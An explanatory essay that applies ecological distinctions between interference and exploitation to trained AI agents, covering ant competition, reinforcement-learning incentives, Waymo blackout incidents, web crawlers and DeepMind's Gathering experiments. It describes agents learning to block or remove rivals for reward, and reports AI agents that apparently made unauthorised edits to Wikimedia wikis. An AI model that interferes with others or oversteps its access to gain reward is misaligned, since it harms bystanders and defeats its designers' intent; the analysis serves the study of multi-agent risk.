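# How trained agents come to interfere with other agents, and whether side-effect penalties prevent it

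## What interference means in ecology and in machine learning

In ecology, interference is competition in which one organism directly keeps another from acting or from reaching something it needs. The ant *Novomessor cockerelli*, which lives in the deserts of the southwestern United States and northern Mexico, does this to the red harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*. Both collect seeds. Early in the morning, before the harvester ants become active, *N. cockerelli* workers fill the harvesters' nest entrances with sand. *Nest-plugging* (1988) reports that in the Lower Sonoran desert, this delays the start of the harvesters' activity by one to three hours. Midday heat then forces the colony back inside, and the ants don't forage faster to make up for the lost time, so a plugged colony brings in less food even though the seeds are still there.

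Two plants that draw on the same soil nitrogen also compete, but neither acts on the other. Each takes up nitrogen that the other then cannot use. Ecologists call this exploitation. It can be just as deadly as interference, since a plant with many roots may lower the soil nitrogen so far that its neighbours die.

The same distinction helps describe artificial agents. An agent is any system, person or animal that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Engineers train software and robots to reach goals by rewarding success, and such a system may learn to disable, block or displace other agents because that raises its reward, even though nobody asked for it. A rival is any other agent, human or artificial, whose activity overlaps with the trained agent's, whether or not it is hostile. One proposed safeguard subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to how much the agent has changed the world.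 Whether that works depends a good deal on why the agent interferes, a question ecologists have debated about animals for decades.

### Two mechanisms

A definition that separates the two cleanly comes from *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude*. Exploitation occurs when others consume or control a resource, so that less of it remains. Interference occurs when dealings with others reduce access to a resource that is still present. The simplest model of feeding makes the difference exact. A forager's intake rate is

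f = aR,

where R is the density of the resource and a is the forager's efficiency in finding and taking it. In this equation other foragers can do harm only by lowering R. If intake drops when more foragers arrive, and R has not changed, exploitation cannot be the reason.

In *The Meanings of Competition*, Birch (1957) identified four uses of the word "competition" and recommended keeping only the strictest, in which animals compete when they use a common resource that is in short supply, or when they harm one another in seeking a resource that is plentiful. Birch rejected a looser meaning that included any interference of one species with another, whether or not they used the same resources. The looser meaning is more useful for artificial agents. A robot that cuts the power to a security camera interferes with whoever was watching, even if the robot and the watcher want none of the same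 things.

By the 1980s the two-way division was standard, and Maurer (1984), in *Interference and Exploitation in Bird Communities*, credited it in part to a 1967 work by the ecologist R. S. Miller. Maurer's complaint was that almost everyone then ignored it. Studies of birds either assumed that all competition was exploitation or assumed that the mechanism made no difference to the result. He blamed the standard mathematical model, the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which the population x of one species changes at the rate

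dx/dt = x(r − px − qy).

Here r is the growth rate without crowding, p measures how much members of the species hold each other back, and q measures how much each of the y members of the competing species holds them back. The same q could apply whether *N. cockerelli* lowered the harvester ants' numbers by eating their seeds or by burying their nest entrances, so q doesn't show how the harm comes about. *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management*, which applies such equations to two owl species, therefore splits the competition terms into a resource part and an interference part.

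Field experiments have the same difficulty. In *An experimental study of competition between seed-eating desert rodents and ants*, researchers excluded rodents from some plots of a tenth of a hectare and ants from others. Without rodents, the number of ant colonies rose by 71 percent compared with untouched plots. Without ants, the number of rodents rose by 20 percent and their total mass by 29 percent. These results show that rodents and ants compete, but not how. The evidence for exploitation is that seeds in the soil, and the annual plants that grow from them, were more numerous where the researchers had kept rodents and ants out. Macmillan's *Competition can occur through exploitation or direct interference*, a textbook chapter, uses these animals as its example of exploitation.

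Most real competition mixes the two. A native species of thrips, a tiny plant-feeding insect, outcompeted an invasive one by spending more time both feeding and guarding its food. Plants scramble for root space, and some also release chemicals that stunt their neighbours.

Maurer classified interference using a scheme that the ecologist Thomas Schoener had published in 1983. An organism may occupy a space that another needs, such as a nest hole; it may defend a territory; or it may do harm in chance encounters while moving about. Maurer then divided the encounters into active interference, where an animal acts to keep a competitor from food, and passive interference, where it gets in the way without aggression. Two birds of different species may spoil each other's hunting because their paths cross. A bird may also frighten prey, without eating it, into hiding places that a second species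 cannot reach. Observers easily miss such events, so the absence of fights is poor evidence that a community is free of interference.

A harmful act can work without physical obstruction. The ant *Conomyrma bicolor* surrounds the nests of other desert ants and drops small stones down the entrances, and the colonies inside stop foraging. Möglich and Alpert (1979), in *Stone dropping by Conomyrma bicolor*, could not fully explain why, but had circumstantial evidence that the stones act as a mechanical signal. If so, the colonies stop foraging even though they could still leave their nests.

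### Apparent competition, contest and scramble

Two species can also reduce each other's numbers without sharing a resource or coming into contact. When people introduced snowshoe hares to Newfoundland, the range of the native arctic hares shrank. Some ecologists attributed this to the hares' overlapping needs, but others found predation by lynx a more plausible cause. In their account, the snowshoe hares fed a lynx population that had been short of food, and the growing number of lynx then drove the arctic hares, which are worse at escaping them, out of the woodland. In 1977, Robert Holt gave the name "apparent competition" to this pattern, in which two prey species harm each other through a shared enemy. A census of the prey alone would look the same as if they were competing.

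Another pair of terms, contest and scramble, causes more confusion, because popular accounts often treat contest as a synonym for interference and scramble as a synonym for exploitation. Contest and scramble describe how a resource ends up divided, whereas interference and exploitation describe how one competitor harms another. In a contest, one or a few individuals get all they need and the rest get little or nothing. In a scramble, everyone has access and the shares are roughly equal, so in a bad year nobody may get enough. The tallest trees in a forest take most of the light merely by growing above the others, which is exploitation even though the division is very unequal. Members of a dense flock interfere with one another when they keep getting in each other's way, yet they may share the loss evenly. Seeing that one party ended up with everything is therefore not enough to tell whether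 it did so through interference or exploitation.

### Accident or strategy

Early mechanistic models of interference used mathematics from chemistry, where molecules collide at a rate that depends on how many there are. The models assumed that foragers who met would lose time squabbling, so interference was a by-product of crowding. They did not explain why an animal would interfere. The biologists Jaap van der Meer and Bruno Ens objected in 1997 that such models treat animals as "aimless billiard balls", bound to fight whenever they meet. Later modellers gave the animals a choice and worked out which option natural selection would favour.

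In their unpublished manuscript *Why do foragers fight for food?*, Vahl, van Doorn and Weissing tried to bring those later models together. They had in mind situations like that of a shorebird such as an oystercatcher, which takes time to open a mussel. Meanwhile, a neighbour can walk over and try to take it. Every forager in the model is searching for food, handling an item it has found, or fighting. When a searcher comes upon a handler, each chooses to "dare" or to "be careful" without knowing the other's choice. If only one dares, it gets the food. If neither does, each has an even chance of getting it. If both dare, they fight.

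A stripped-down version, which leaves out the time that fights take, shows how the reasoning goes. Let v be the energy in the food, c the energy that a fight costs each bird, and α the probability that the searcher wins. The searcher's expected gain is then:

| | Handler dares | Handler is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher dares | αv − c | v |
| Searcher is careful | 0 | v/2 |

A searcher always does better by daring against a careful handler, but against a daring one it does better only if αv is greater than c, the loss from fighting. For the handler, the corresponding condition is that (1 − α)v is greater than c. When food is valuable and the loss from fighting is small, both birds should dare, and fights will be common. When c is greater than what either bird can expect to win, two opposite customs are stable. Either handlers always dare and searchers give way, or the reverse. Under either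 custom, a bird that broke it would do worse.

These features remain in the full model, which counts time as well as energy. Vahl and colleagues found that foragers should generally make their aggression depend on whether they are searching or handling, and that different stable strategies can arise under the same ecological conditions. Under a substantial range of conditions, selection also favours behaviour that keeps intake from falling as crowding increases. For instance, if searchers always give way, no forager wastes energy on fights. Evolution therefore may or may not produce the drop in intake that the older models assumed.

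Ecologists still have no settled theory of interference. Vahl and colleagues compared closely related models and found that some predict more fights when foragers meet competitors often, some predict fewer, and some predict no effect. They trace much of the disagreement to small differences in how flexibly the modelled animals can behave, which is a reason for caution in applying any one prediction to artificial agents. The more general point, that aggression follows from what the aggressor stands to gain and lose, does not depend on those details.

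Maurer argued that active interference should be more likely when resources are plentiful, because fighting and guarding use up energy and an animal needs a rich supply nearby to replace it. In the Lotka–Volterra picture, by contrast, competition eases when resources are plentiful. Maurer expected active interference and territories where food is abundant, concentrated and predictable, and exploitation alone where it is rare and scattered. Passive interference should occur wherever food is concentrated, because animals meet there. He admitted that the bird studies available to him were not rigorous enough to test the scheme. If the scheme holds even roughly, an ample supply does not prevent interference, which agrees with the second half of Birch's definition.

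The harvester ants show how hard it is to tell accident from strategy by watching. *The Effects of Proximity and Colony Age on Interspecific Interference Competition* (Barton, Sanders and Gordon, 2002) reports that *N. cockerelli* (listed under an older genus name, *Aphaenogaster*) plugged nearby colonies more often than distant ones and, among the more distant colonies, plugged older ones more often than younger ones. A strategy aimed at the most harmful competitors would produce that pattern. Workers that wander out from home and plug whatever nest they come across might also produce it, if older nests are easier to find. The plugging itself is evidence against pure accident, because ants would not fill a nest entrance with sand just by bumping into it.

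The difference affects how large a penalty is needed to prevent interference. A small penalty may be enough for an agent that gets in a rival's way by accident, since it loses little by going around, but an agent that gains from blocking its rival will keep doing so unless the penalty outweighs the gain.

### Terms from machine learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Its policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The policy of the birds in the model above consists of only two probabilities, that of daring as a searcher and that of daring as a handler.

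Most such systems discount the future, which means that they count a later reward for less than an immediate one. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its face value; if γ is 0.99, for about 90 percent. The setting matters here because blocking a rival often costs something at once and pays off only later.

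A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not want, such as a delivery robot leaving its cart across a wheelchair ramp. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, *N. cockerelli* gets no food directly from plugging a nest. If plugging a nest benefits *N. cockerelli*, it does so by leaving seeds that the harvesters would otherwise have collected.

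Natural selection and reinforcement learning both retain behaviour that succeeds, whether or not anybody intended it. Unlike natural selection, reinforcement learning has a designer who chooses what counts as success by writing the reward. Every proposal to penalise side effects relies on the designer's ability to change that reward.

Two of the ecological terms already have other meanings in machine learning. "Exploitation" usually means choosing the action that has worked best so far, as opposed to exploring others, and does not refer to using up a shared resource. "Interference" often means that learning a new task damages what a system had learned about an old one. Researchers who work on side effects do use the word for an agent's meddling with the world around it, but often only for meddling that a side-effect penalty itself provokes. That sense is much narrower than the ecologists'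 and would exclude the ants.

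## How to classify what one agent does to another

When neighbours bury the entrance of a harvester ant colony, ecologists can explain how the burial reduces the colony's food while still disagreeing about why the neighbours do it. We can classify an artificial agent's behaviour in the same two ways, by how it makes a rival lose and by why the agent does it. This is a new application of ecology to AI, which we use here to judge side-effect penalties, and is not a standard scheme in either field.

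Answering either question requires identifying the rival first, because one act can harm several parties in different ways. For example, a program that overloads a website prevents readers from loading its pages and makes the site's engineers spend their evening fixing it.

### The route by which a rival loses

An agent disables a rival when it takes away the rival's ability to act, for instance by switching off a program, damaging a robot or revoking a password. It blocks a rival when it stops the rival from reaching some place or resource, though the rival can still act. It displaces a rival when it takes over the rival's position, though the rival still functions and the job still exists. It deprives a rival when it uses up something that both need. It may also harm a rival through a third party, whose response does the damage.

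Disabling, blocking and displacing are interference, and depriving is exploitation. Harm through a third party can be either or neither. If an agent persuades an administrator to suspend a competing program's account, the agent has disabled its rival through the administrator. If the third party acts for its own reasons, as the lynx did in Newfoundland, the pattern is apparent competition. Macmillan's textbook chapter describes an intermediate case. Some researchers suspect that the flammable oils in certain eucalyptus leaves are an adaptation that promotes frequent fires in the leaf litter, which kill the seedlings of competing species. The tree never touches the seedlings, but if the hypothesis is right, the oils persist because the fires kill its competitors. It seems best to classify such cases by what finally happens to the rival, here disabling, and to record the intermediary separately.

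Schoener's 1983 scheme, part of which Maurer applied to birds, has six mechanisms in all. Most of them have a counterpart among machines:

| Schoener's mechanism | What happens in nature | Route | Counterpart in software and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumptive | One organism takes food, water or light that another needs | Depriving | Close: processor time, bandwidth, a shared budget |
| Preemptive | One organism occupies a space before another can | Blocking, with doubtful cases | Close: a charging bay, a lock on a file |
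| Overgrowth | One organism grows over another and smothers or shades it | Disabling or blocking | None |
| Chemical | One organism releases a substance that harms others | Disabling | By analogy only: corrupted data in a shared store |
| Territorial | One organism defends an area | Blocking | Close, if the agent can detect and repel others |
| Encounter | Moving organisms meet, and one loses time, food or health | Blocking or disabling | Close: robots in a corridor, programs writing to one file |

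Overgrowth doesn't apply to machines because they don't grow. A program that copies itself until a disk is full looks similar, but it harms other programs by using up disk space, so the mechanism is consumptive. Chemical interference does apply in one respect. A toxin in the soil keeps doing harm after the plant that made it dies, and corrupted records keep causing errors in other programs after the agent that wrote them stops, so removing the agent does not restore its rival.

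Schoener's list omits displacement from a role, which software can do to another agent, because ant colonies have no access rights that a rival could revoke and no employer who could reassign their work. The list also covers only competitors, so it leaves out cases such as the robot that cuts the power to a security camera.

### The reason the agent does it

Interference is an accident if the harm adds nothing to the agent's reward, even if the agent could predict the harm. A robot that takes the shortest path through somebody's workspace gains from the short path but not from the disruption. Interference helps with the task if the agent collects more reward when the rival is out of the way. A side-effect penalty can also reward interference. For example, a robot that loses reward whenever the furniture moves could do better by stopping a visitor from rearranging the chairs. Interference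 is punishment if the agent gives up reward to harm a rival for something the rival did earlier. Punishment can also help with the task if the rival behaves differently afterwards, but it deserves its own category because it depends on the rival's past conduct and cannot deter a rival that cannot learn.

An experimenter can test why one agent interferes with another by changing one thing and training the interfering agent again. For example, if a robot keeps closing a door in front of another robot, the experimenter can add a second door so that closing the first no longer slows the other robot. If the retrained robot still closes the first door, it probably gains something else from doing so, such as keeping out a draught. If removing a side-effect penalty ends the behaviour, the penalty caused it. If the behaviour ends only when the other robot can no longer adapt its own behaviour, the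 likely reason is deterrence. Retraining matters because a robot that learned to close the door to slow its rival may keep closing it after this no longer works.

Neither question settles whether the interference is acceptable, since a robot that pulls a child back from a road also blocks somebody.

### What "unintended" means

People often call harmful behaviour by AI systems unintended, usually meaning that the designer did not ask for it or want it. The agent may still have chosen the behaviour as a means to a goal.

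In a hypothetical warehouse, an engineer rewards a robot for each parcel it delivers. The robot shares a lift with another robot and learns to shut a fire door behind it, which delays the other robot and leaves the lift free. Shutting the door is a side effect for the engineer, who never thought about it, but an instrumental goal for the robot, because it lets the robot deliver more parcels. A robot trained where the door did not slow the other robot would not learn to shut it.

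Calling the shut door a means in this sense implies only that training kept the behaviour because of its effect on the rival. The robot need not be aware of that effect or act out of malice. The distinction still matters in practice, because an engineer who thinks the shut door is an accident may fit better sensors so that the robot notices others sooner. If the robot gains by delaying others, those sensors will help it shut the door at the right moment.

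### A test with three runs

The routes often operate together, and then it helps to know how much of the loss each one causes. In a simulation, an experimenter can find out by measuring the rival's return, meaning its total reward, under three conditions:

| Agent | Resource | Rival's return |
|---|---|---|
| Present but idle | Untouched | 10 |
| Active | Depleted by the agent | 4 |
| Absent | Depleted as before | 7 |

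The active agent reduces its rival's earnings by 10 − 4 = 6. In the last run, the agent is absent, and the experimenter removes what it took in the second run, in the same amounts and at the same times. The rival now earns 7, so depletion alone reduces its earnings by 10 − 7 = 3, which is the loss from exploitation. The remaining loss of 7 − 4 = 3 occurs only when the agent is present and acting, and is the loss from interference. Where chance affects the results, each figure should be an average over many runs.

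The experimenter must remove only what the agent took, because lowering the resource to its level at the end of the second run would also remove what the rival consumed and so exaggerate exploitation. In Maurer's account, some birds frighten prey into hiding. A replay that removes only what those birds ate leaves the frightened prey available, so the loss caused by hiding counts as interference, as it did for Maurer.

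Field ecologists can rarely do the last run. In a study that Maurer reviewed, a researcher removed the broods of blue tits from an English oak wood, and the great tit nestlings there grew heavier than those in a comparison area. Maurer inferred that the blue tits had been taking enough caterpillars to affect the great tits. But the experiment only compares having blue tit broods with not having them, so it measures the total loss and not how much of it came from the caterpillars they took. To measure that, the researcher would have needed another plot with no blue tit broods, where somebody picked off as many caterpillars as the blue tits would have taken. Maurer also pointed out that a measurable drop in food does not prove exploitation, because enough may remain for the other species. In that case, the return in the last run of the three-run test would still be 10.

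The even split of 3 and 3 depends on the assumption that each route does the same damage whether or not the other is at work. Suppose the rival earns 8 in a fourth run, where the agent is active but the experimenter immediately replaces whatever it takes. With the resource kept full, interference would reduce the rival's earnings by only 10 − 8 = 2. Letting the resource run down as well would reduce them by a further 8 − 4 = 4. The total is still 6, but the split is now 2 and 4.

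Both calculations are correct. Depletion alone lowers the return by 3 and interference alone lowers it by 2, but together they lower it by 6. The extra 1 arises only when both occur. For example, a robot locked out of one storeroom loses little while the other is full, but much more once the other is empty. There is no fact about which of the two caused the extra loss. One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over the two orders of calculation and attributes 2.5 to interference and 3.5 to depletion, though the four returns are more informative than this average.

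The routes can also reinforce each other. An agent may be able to take so much of the resource only because it has locked its rival out. The replay then counts all the depletion as exploitation, even though the lock made some of it possible. Measuring how much the agent takes when it cannot interfere would reveal this.

### Driverless cars and a flooded queue

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. At least three directly hindered emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

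The route is blocking, because the crews could still act and the fires were still there to fight, but a car stood between them. The evidence supports accident as the reason, since a taxi does its task no better when a fire engine has to wait. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them, so some cars waited and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. This is the company's own explanation, but nothing in the city's account contradicts it.

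Such blocking also happens outside blackouts. In June 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reported that a deputy constable had to take the wheel of an empty Waymo car that was obstructing crews after a fatal gas explosion. A month later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning a lack of ability. A pattern of interference can therefore consist entirely of accidents, so frequency alone is poor evidence of a motive.

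Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will penalize a company when the obstruction lasts more than 30 minutes. The fine gives the company a reason to prevent blocking, but it changes what the car does only if the company changes the car.

The blackout also overloaded Waymo's remote staff, who had a fixed amount of time to answer requests from stalled cars. The SFCTA records that Waymo also blamed the surge in requests for slow answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials complained of one response that took almost an hour. The route here is depriving, because the requests used up attention that firefighters needed, and again no car gained from the firefighters' wait. A single breakdown could harm the same crew twice, by leaving a car in the road and by occupying the staff who could have moved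 it. First responders also lost time removing at least two of the 63 or more cars that had to be retrieved by hand.

An agent could flood a queue in the same way to block a rival. Suppose two programs share a server that runs jobs in order of arrival, and one of them submits a thousand pointless jobs so that the other's job runs too late. If the experimenter replays those thousand jobs with the agent gone, the rival suffers just as much, so the three-run test assigns the entire loss to exploitation. That is misleading, because the agent had no use for the server time except to block its rival. The test measures how a loss comes about, so the experimenter still has to ask the second question to find out why: would the agent have submitted the jobs if its rival had not been waiting? It would not have, whereas the taxis would have asked for help whether or not firefighters were calling.

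### Web crawlers and human readers

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, often to collect data for training AI models. Crawlers use the same servers as human readers, but their requests tend to take more resources to serve. Wikimedia, the organisation that hosts Wikipedia, attributes this to caches, which store recently requested pages. People mostly want popular pages, which a cache can supply using few resources. Crawlers request obscure pages too, so more of their requests go to the main data centre. Bots accounted for 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but 65 percent of its most resource-intensive traffic.

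The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, described an incident that shows how this reaches readers. Many people played a video of Jimmy Carter's 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan at the same time, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Wikimedia would normally expect to cope with such a spike, but the bandwidth used by multimedia downloads had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of programs that scrape images. The viewers set off the slowdown, but the crawlers were already using much of the spare capacity. Neither group would necessarily have slowed the site alone, so there is the same difficulty of dividing a joint loss, this time between two groups that were both using up capacity.

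Ordinary crawling therefore counts as depriving, and as an accident. Replaying the crawlers' requests from the server logs, with no crawler running, should slow readers just as much, and a crawler does not benefit from the delay.

More recent events are harder to classify. In October 2026, Sabah's *Wikipedia’yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026) reported that the Wikimedia Foundation had traced a major outage that May to OpenAI agents, citing millions of automated requests and unauthorised edits to pages. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* covers the same accusation. The requests used up capacity, as a crawler's do, but when a service fails altogether, its operator has good reason to say that the agents disabled it. The edits changed pages that other people maintain and rely on, so any harm they did came from something other than using up capacity.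 The press called the agents "rogue" and out of control, which implies that OpenAI did not want this to happen. That description doesn't establish whether editing the pages helped the agents with their tasks. Determining that would require their instructions and a record of what they did.

### Taxi drivers and displacement

In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, San Francisco drivers for ride-hailing apps accuse Waymo of putting them out of business with its driverless taxis. One driver with 12 years of experience now works 12 hours a day to make ends meet and blames driverless cars for lower fares.

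By the definitions above, Waymo is mostly depriving these drivers, although in everyday speech we would say it is displacing them. They still have their position, since they can log in and accept passengers. But passengers are a limited resource and Waymo is serving some of them, so the drivers have fewer passengers, and each pays less. It would be displacement if a taxi company gave a driver's shift to a machine, or if a software agent got itself assigned to a route that a dispatcher had already given to somebody else. The losses might be equally severe, but they call for different remedies. A cap on the number of driverless taxis would address the loss of passengers, while a rule about who may change an assignment would address an agent that takes over other workers' assignments.

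Waymo carries passengers because that is its task. A robotaxi needs passengers, but it does not need the human driver to go without them. When the number of passengers is fixed, however, needing passengers is nearly the same as needing the driver to lose them, because every gain for the agent is a loss for its rival. The second question, whether the agent needs its rival to lose, then has no sharp answer.

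### Occupying a place first

University of Texas' *Interspecific Competition* calls competition for space "pre-emptive", since it often depends on who arrives first, and lists it alongside exploitation and interference without assigning it to either. It could reasonably count as exploitation, because a bird that settles in a nest hole uses up a resource without touching any other bird. It could also reasonably count as interference, because the hole still exists and becomes available again once the bird leaves, unlike an eaten seed. Maurer followed Schoener in counting pre-emptive competition as interference.

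For machines, it makes sense to ask what the agent is doing with the place. If a delivery robot is charging in the only bay while a second robot has a flat battery, the first robot is using the bay, and the case is exploitation. If the first robot stays after its battery is full, it is no longer consuming anything, and the case is blocking. A place may also matter only because it leads somewhere else. The stalled taxis were in the lane for their own purposes, but the firefighters wanted the lane only to reach the fire, so the taxis blocked them.

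In such cases, the result of the three-run test depends on what the experimenter counts as a resource. If the bay counts, the experimenter must keep it occupied for the same hours in the last run, perhaps with a crate, and the rival's loss will appear as exploitation. If only the electricity counts, the bay stays empty in the last run and the loss appears as interference. The experimenter should decide which things count as resources before starting.

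An idle agent can also obstruct a rival just by being present. Suppose the rival would earn 12 with the agent gone and the resource untouched, but earns only 10 when the agent is present and idle. The agent's presence alone then lowers the rival's earnings by 2, and depletion lowers them by 12 − 7 = 5 rather than 3. The simple version of the test is reliable only if the idle agent waits where it doesn't affect the rival.

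### Taxonomies that sort by incentives

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts what goes wrong between agents into three types, starting from what the agents want. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when competing sellers keep prices up. The paper also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these, including unequal information, lack of trust, and feedback between systems that adapt to each other.

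During the blackout, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Classified by route and reason, a taxi blocking another taxi is the same as a taxi blocking a fire engine, because both are accidental blocking. Looking at incentives adds that the jam between taxis is clearly miscoordination, since the cars belong to one fleet and none gains from it. Better communication or a convention about who moves first might be enough to resolve it.

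The fire engine fits less well. Its crew and the taxi had different goals, but the taxi was stuck, not pursuing its own goal at the crew's expense. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some risks come from agents' general incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives, and they set aside any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system. One stalled car on an otherwise ordinary street poses such a risk.

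Sorting by incentives also groups together cases that the routes separate. Crawlers that degrade a shared website and a program that locks its competitor out of a server can both count as conflict, since in both cases the agents' goals differ and one side is harmed. But a limit on requests would help only against the crawlers, because the program needs just one request to lock out its competitor. The two-question procedure misses collusion, such as the agreement between two sellers, because it examines one agent's effect on one rival at a time.

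Hammond and colleagues regard one earlier taxonomy as the closest to theirs. It starts from over-optimisation, in which a system pursues a measure so hard that its behaviour departs from what the designer intended, for example because conditions have changed or the system's model of the world is inaccurate. A taxonomy of this kind helps to locate the fault in the design. The warehouse robot's fault, for instance, is a reward that counts parcels but not the other robot's delay. Classifying by route shows the engineer what to protect, in this case passage through the door. Classifying by incentive indicates whether the robot will follow the remedy. Two taxis from one fleet lose nothing by following a rule about who moves first, but the warehouse robot delivers fewer parcels if it follows a rule to leave the door open, and further training will favour any way round the rule that it happens to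 find.

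## When training teaches an agent to interfere

The warehouse robot shuts the fire door because the other robot's delay brings it more parcels than it loses by stopping to close the door. In general, reward learning reinforces interference when the reward an agent gains from its rival's absence exceeds the reward it gives up to remove the rival. The ornithologist Jerram Brown proposed a similar condition for animals in 1964. He argued that natural selection favours fighting over food or space only where exclusive use is worth more than the time, energy and risk of defending it. Ecologists call a resource that meets this condition economically defendable. A bird may benefit from guarding a berry bush, but not from guarding a swarm of insects that drifts across a valley.

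### Costs and gains in a patch of apples

Suppose an agent collects u apples per step while a rival is present and v apples per step when alone. Removing the rival takes k steps, during which the agent collects nothing, and keeps the rival away for D steps. Removal pays if

D(v − u) > ku.

If two agents equally share a patch that yields one apple per step, each collects ½ apple per step (u), and either would collect 1 alone (v). If one agent spends two steps removing the other for 25 steps, it loses 1 apple and gains 12.5. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, the expected gain of 1.25 apples would exceed the loss.

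The result changes with the yield of the patch. If neither agent can eat more than one apple per step, the figures are:

| Apples per step | Lost during removal | Gained afterwards | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 | +5.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5 | +11.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.25 | +4.75 |
| 2 or more | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Once the patch yields more than both agents can eat, removing the rival brings a loss and no gain. When the patch yields very little, there is little to gain. If a fight also used up energy worth six apples, removal would be worthwhile only in the second row. This may explain why Maurer expected birds to fight where food is plentiful, while the simulated agents below fight when it is scarce. Birds need energy to fight, but the simulated agents mostly lose time, in which they could have collected little anyway when food is scarce.

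Crowding weakens the incentive to remove another agent, because everyone who remains shares the benefit. If twelve agents share one apple per step, removing one raises each survivor's share from 1/12 to 1/11. Over 25 steps the attacker gains 0.19 apples, barely more than the 0.17 it gave up. With fourteen agents, the attacker gives up more than it gains.

Discounting also weakens the incentive to interfere, because the loss comes before the gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 12.5 apples are worth about 10.9 at the moment of decision. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth 0.25, less than the discounted loss of 0.75. In this example, an agent with a factor below about 0.71 should leave its rival alone.

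An agent also has to discover that removal pays. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and the second term is the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′. A successful attack brings no reward by itself. But it leads to a situation in which the agent is alone with the apples, and the high value of that situation raises the estimate for attacking. If the agent's random attempts always miss, its estimate for attacking remains low, however much a hit would be worth.

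### Scarcity and aim

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, gave an early demonstration using a two-player game called Gathering. The players move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Hits carry no reward or penalty, so players gain from firing only through a better chance at the apples.

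Each player used Q-learning with its own small neural network and treated the other player as part of the environment. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and training ran for 40 million steps. The experimenters varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit removed a player from the game, and they measured how often the players fired while both were in the game.

Players became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removal was short. The differences appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed with further training, it nearly always rose. Players with a higher discount factor also fired more, as we would expect if the benefit comes later. But even these players did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one player could collect them (bottom row of the table).

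Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often a player fired, so a player firing at nothing would also count as aggressive. But random firing would not explain why aggression depended on both the supply of apples and how long a hit player was removed from the game.

Players with larger networks also attacked more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming. A player can collect apples while almost ignoring its opponent, but to hit a moving opponent it must track where that opponent is. In their second game, Wolfpack, larger networks made the players more cooperative. Two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it, and hunting together is the harder skill. A more capable agent is therefore better at whatever is hard to learn, which is interference in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

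In Gathering, players attacked less often when each could learn from a larger store of past moves, whereas larger networks had the opposite effect. The extra experience probably improved players' dodging more than their aim. In the inequality, better dodging raises k, the time it takes to remove a rival.

The inequality leaves out the rival's ability to attack, which mattered in this game. Leibo and colleagues matched players trained in harsh conditions against players trained in mild ones and recorded what each earned. In most of the settings where individual and joint interests conflicted, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned more by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but both earned more when neither was aggressive than when both were. Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing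 an aggressive one got no such time. An agent may therefore learn to attack partly because its rival has learned to.

### Attacks that protect the stock

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the players take. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues and also from 2017, introduces a game in which overharvesting can destroy the supply, as it can with fish stocks and pastures. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and if the players strip an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. A beam again removes anyone it hits, this time for 25 steps, and the attacker loses only the time spent chasing and aiming.

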